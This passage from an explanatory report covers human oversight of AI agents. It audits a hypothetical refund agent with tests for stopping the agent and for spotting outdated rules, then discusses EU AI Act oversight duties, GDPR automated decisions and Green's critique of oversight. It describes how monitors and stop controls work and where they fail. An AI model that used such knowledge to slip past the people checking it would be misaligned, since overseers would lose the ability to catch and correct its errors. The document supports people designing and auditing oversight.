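Too much information can make the work of AI systems hard to check. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone checking their steps would have had to read 7,230 words. Passi and Singh recommend showing people a few signs that would reveal a serious problem in time. In the biology lab, a researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which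 should alternate when it walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. A refund reviewer could similarly watch the share of scanned returns that warehouse staff find empty.

To run the test, the auditor chooses an ordinary morning, gets a senior manager's consent and asks the reviewer on duty to stop the agent. The auditor records how long payments keep going out and whether anyone can list the half-finished requests. The reviewer should also be able to suspend a single rule, which a company will need to do far more often than stop the whole agent. Passi and Singh advise organisations to decide in advance who may halt an agent, revoke its access or require it to repeat a task. Organisations should also secure access to the agent's logs in the purchase contract, since a supplier may be less helpful after an incident.

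Staff don't have to match the agent's speed to pass. The refund desk receives about 2,300 requests a week, which would take more than 190 hours at five minutes each, and four full-time reviewers have 160 hours. They need a plan for which requests to decide first and what to tell customers who have to wait.

### Changing something in the world

The fifth test shows whether anyone in the company would find out that a rule no longer fits current conditions, whereas a seeded case shows whether a reviewer spots an error in one file. The easiest version uses real events. The auditor lists what changed in the past year, such as the courier, the prices or the agent's model, and checks whether anyone reopened a rule in response to each change and how soon.

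If no suitable change has occurred, the auditor can plant one. For example, test customers could return 20 empty boxes through the lockers over a month, each with a normal scan. A manager outside the refund desk would keep a list of these returns and recover the payments. A random sample of 300 cleared requests would have about a 46% chance of including at least one of the 20, but a reviewer would notice that the box was empty only if someone had looked inside. Warehouse staff are more likely to notice, but they need to know whom to tell.

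The company and the auditor should agree beforehand how long staff have to notice that the rule is unsound and what counts as noticing. Someone who finds an empty box and reverses the payment has corrected one case without noticing that the rule is unsound. If a wrong decision could hurt someone, the auditor should run the test on a copy of the system, though that can't show whether people outside the desk would report the change.

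### The verdict on the refund desk

Suppose an auditor runs these tests in month 18, before the company has introduced sampling, practice or expiry dates. Staff can explain four of the ten rules drawn, but can only repeat the text of another five. A reviewer confidently explains the tenth, the scan rule, by saying that an employee always sees the item before the agent pays, but that stopped being true when the lockers opened. The company has also never withdrawn a rule.

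Each of the four reviewers correctly decides between 13 and 17 of the 20 fresh requests, and most of their mistakes are refusals of ordinary claims. None of them can stop the agent. An engineer stops it after 50 minutes, and the reviewers then decide 120 of the 165 requests that arrive in half a day. The lockers already provide a change to test with, so there is no need to plant one. The agent now pays for 59 wrong or empty parcels a month, and nobody has reopened the rule.

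The desk fails because its staff can't tell when a rule has gone wrong, so they control the agent but don't oversee it. The fifth test alone would justify this verdict. But the reviewers still have much of their skill, so the company could probably repair its oversight within months.

The agent may still be deciding well despite this verdict, since the 59 known errors are about 0.6% of the requests it cleared and the rest may be fine. Because most mistakes cost about €30, the auditor could let the agent continue while the company suspends the scan rule, starts regular sampling and prepares for another test in three months. If a system that refuses disability benefits had the same results, people should decide every refusal until the system passes the test.

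### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's human oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A shop's refund agent is almost certainly not high-risk, but a lender could use the same design to decide loan applications.

Under Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives in its amended form, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

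- understand the system's limits and monitor it, so that they can detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation to ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers, the organisations that use these systems, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it, and keep its logs for at least six months. A lender that kept logs for only six months could not compare month 18 with month 1, so anyone investigating a falling escalation rate should keep them longer.

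These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

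That exception matters for systems that accumulate rules. Suppose a lender starts using its agent in 2027 and approves 140 standing rules over the next 18 months. The lender could argue that approving rules is ordinary use and leaves the design unchanged. A regulator could answer that together the rules took nearly all decisions away from people, which is a bigger change than many redesigns. The regulation's wording doesn't settle the question.

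### When almost no output reaches a person

Much of Article 14 seems to assume that someone looks at an output and decides whether to trust it. This almost never happens in a system that escalates 0.2% of its cases. The article's duties can plausibly be read in two ways.

On a system-level reading, people must be able to oversee the system but need not see every decision. Under Article 14, oversight should suit the system's risks and level of autonomy, and the power to "reverse" an output implies that people may sometimes intervene afterwards. The article also requires two people to verify each match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The legislators could have required review of every case for other systems too, but did so only for this kind.

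If the power to override an output "in any particular situation" is read as applying to each case, people can't exercise it over outputs they never see. So a lender that shows its staff only two of every thousand applications has not enabled them to override the outputs for the other 998.

The system-level reading fits the text better. The EDPS also accepts sampling as practical when there are too many decisions to review, though it warns that sampling finds mistakes only after they have taken effect and does nothing for people whose cases aren't selected. But even the system-level reading requires people to monitor the system well enough to detect anomalies, so a lender whose staff saw only escalated applications would probably breach the duty on either reading. The choice between readings matters for a lender that samples well and passes all five tests. Having a person decide every refusal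 would be safest for that lender, since it would also satisfy much of the case-level reading.

The Commission must issue guidelines on applying both articles, and these may settle the question. Meanwhile, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises Article 14 as a list of things overseers should be able to do. An auditor can test these abilities more easily than good intentions.

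### Decisions without a person under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Decisions are exempt if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A refused loan would normally count as significant, while a €30 refund probably would not.

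The person who approved a lender's rules knew nothing about the applicant whom the agent refused a year later, though the lender might argue that this approval means its decisions are not solely automated. Green quotes guidance from European data protection authorities that human involvement must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The EDPS recommends treating a system as automated by default wherever people rely heavily on its recommendations, though its paper offers no legal interpretation. The argument for treating a refusal under a standing rule as solely automated is even stronger, because nobody considers the application.

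If that is right, a falling escalation rate can change a system's legal position without any change in its written policy. In month 1, people at the lender might decide a fifth of the applications. By month 18, the agent might decide nearly all of them alone, so the lender would need one of the exceptions for more decisions. Applicants could use their right to human intervention to send cases back to people, but Green points out that many don't know about the right or lack the means to use it.

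### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green reviewed 41 laws and policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated means, 14 relied on human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. According to Green, most research suggests that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies therefore make defective algorithms look safe without making them safe, and leave the people who operate them to take the blame.

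In a 2016 case, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court was worried about errors and bias but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the sentence in the case because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this reasoning, because a score is useful only if it is allowed to change sentences, and then it needs to be accurate.

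In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition system made a false match. The police chief and the system's suppliers blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible, because they chose to use it.

Green proposes shifting the main burden of oversight from individual operators to institutions. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, a government agency would have to justify its use in writing and show by experiment that people can oversee it as planned. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. City departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly need the city council's approval to use surveillance technology.

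This proposal allows a very low escalation rate. For decisions that need little discretion, Green would let a trustworthy algorithm decide mostly or entirely alone, and warns that too much human involvement could worsen the results. Paying small refunds fits that description fairly well, unlike judging whether a customer is lying.

There are several replies to the claim that people can't oversee algorithms. Green's own review notes an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff using a child welfare screening tool overrode many of its errors. Green also accepts that better methods may help, such as asking people to decide before they see the algorithm's answer, but doubts that training and design can fully solve the problem. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein criticises researchers for drawing general conclusions from highly stylised experiments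 and for treating all human oversight alike. Goldenfein distinguishes legal regimes in which the overseer makes the final decision, operates the system or serves as one input in a supply chain. The refund reviewers made final decisions in month 1 and are closer to operators in month 18, so evidence about one role may not hold for the other.

Green also defines human oversight narrowly, as a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result. The evidence therefore applies more directly to approving requests one by one than to sampling cleared requests or renewing rules. The EDPS shares the concern that human oversight can make defective systems look legitimate, but recommends improving that oversight and adding institutional review. It draws on the legal scholar Johann Laux, who suggests designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be biased or mistaken,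 for example by rotating them and publishing tests of their performance.

Green's argument about blame is harder to answer, and it applies even if oversight works well. The record of the refund company's scan rule names the reviewer who approved it when employees still scanned every parcel. It doesn't name the manager who later installed the lockers without asking which rules depended on those scans. An auditor who finds the 59 wrong refunds should report that manager's decision, along with the decision to leave reviewers no time to look at cleared requests.
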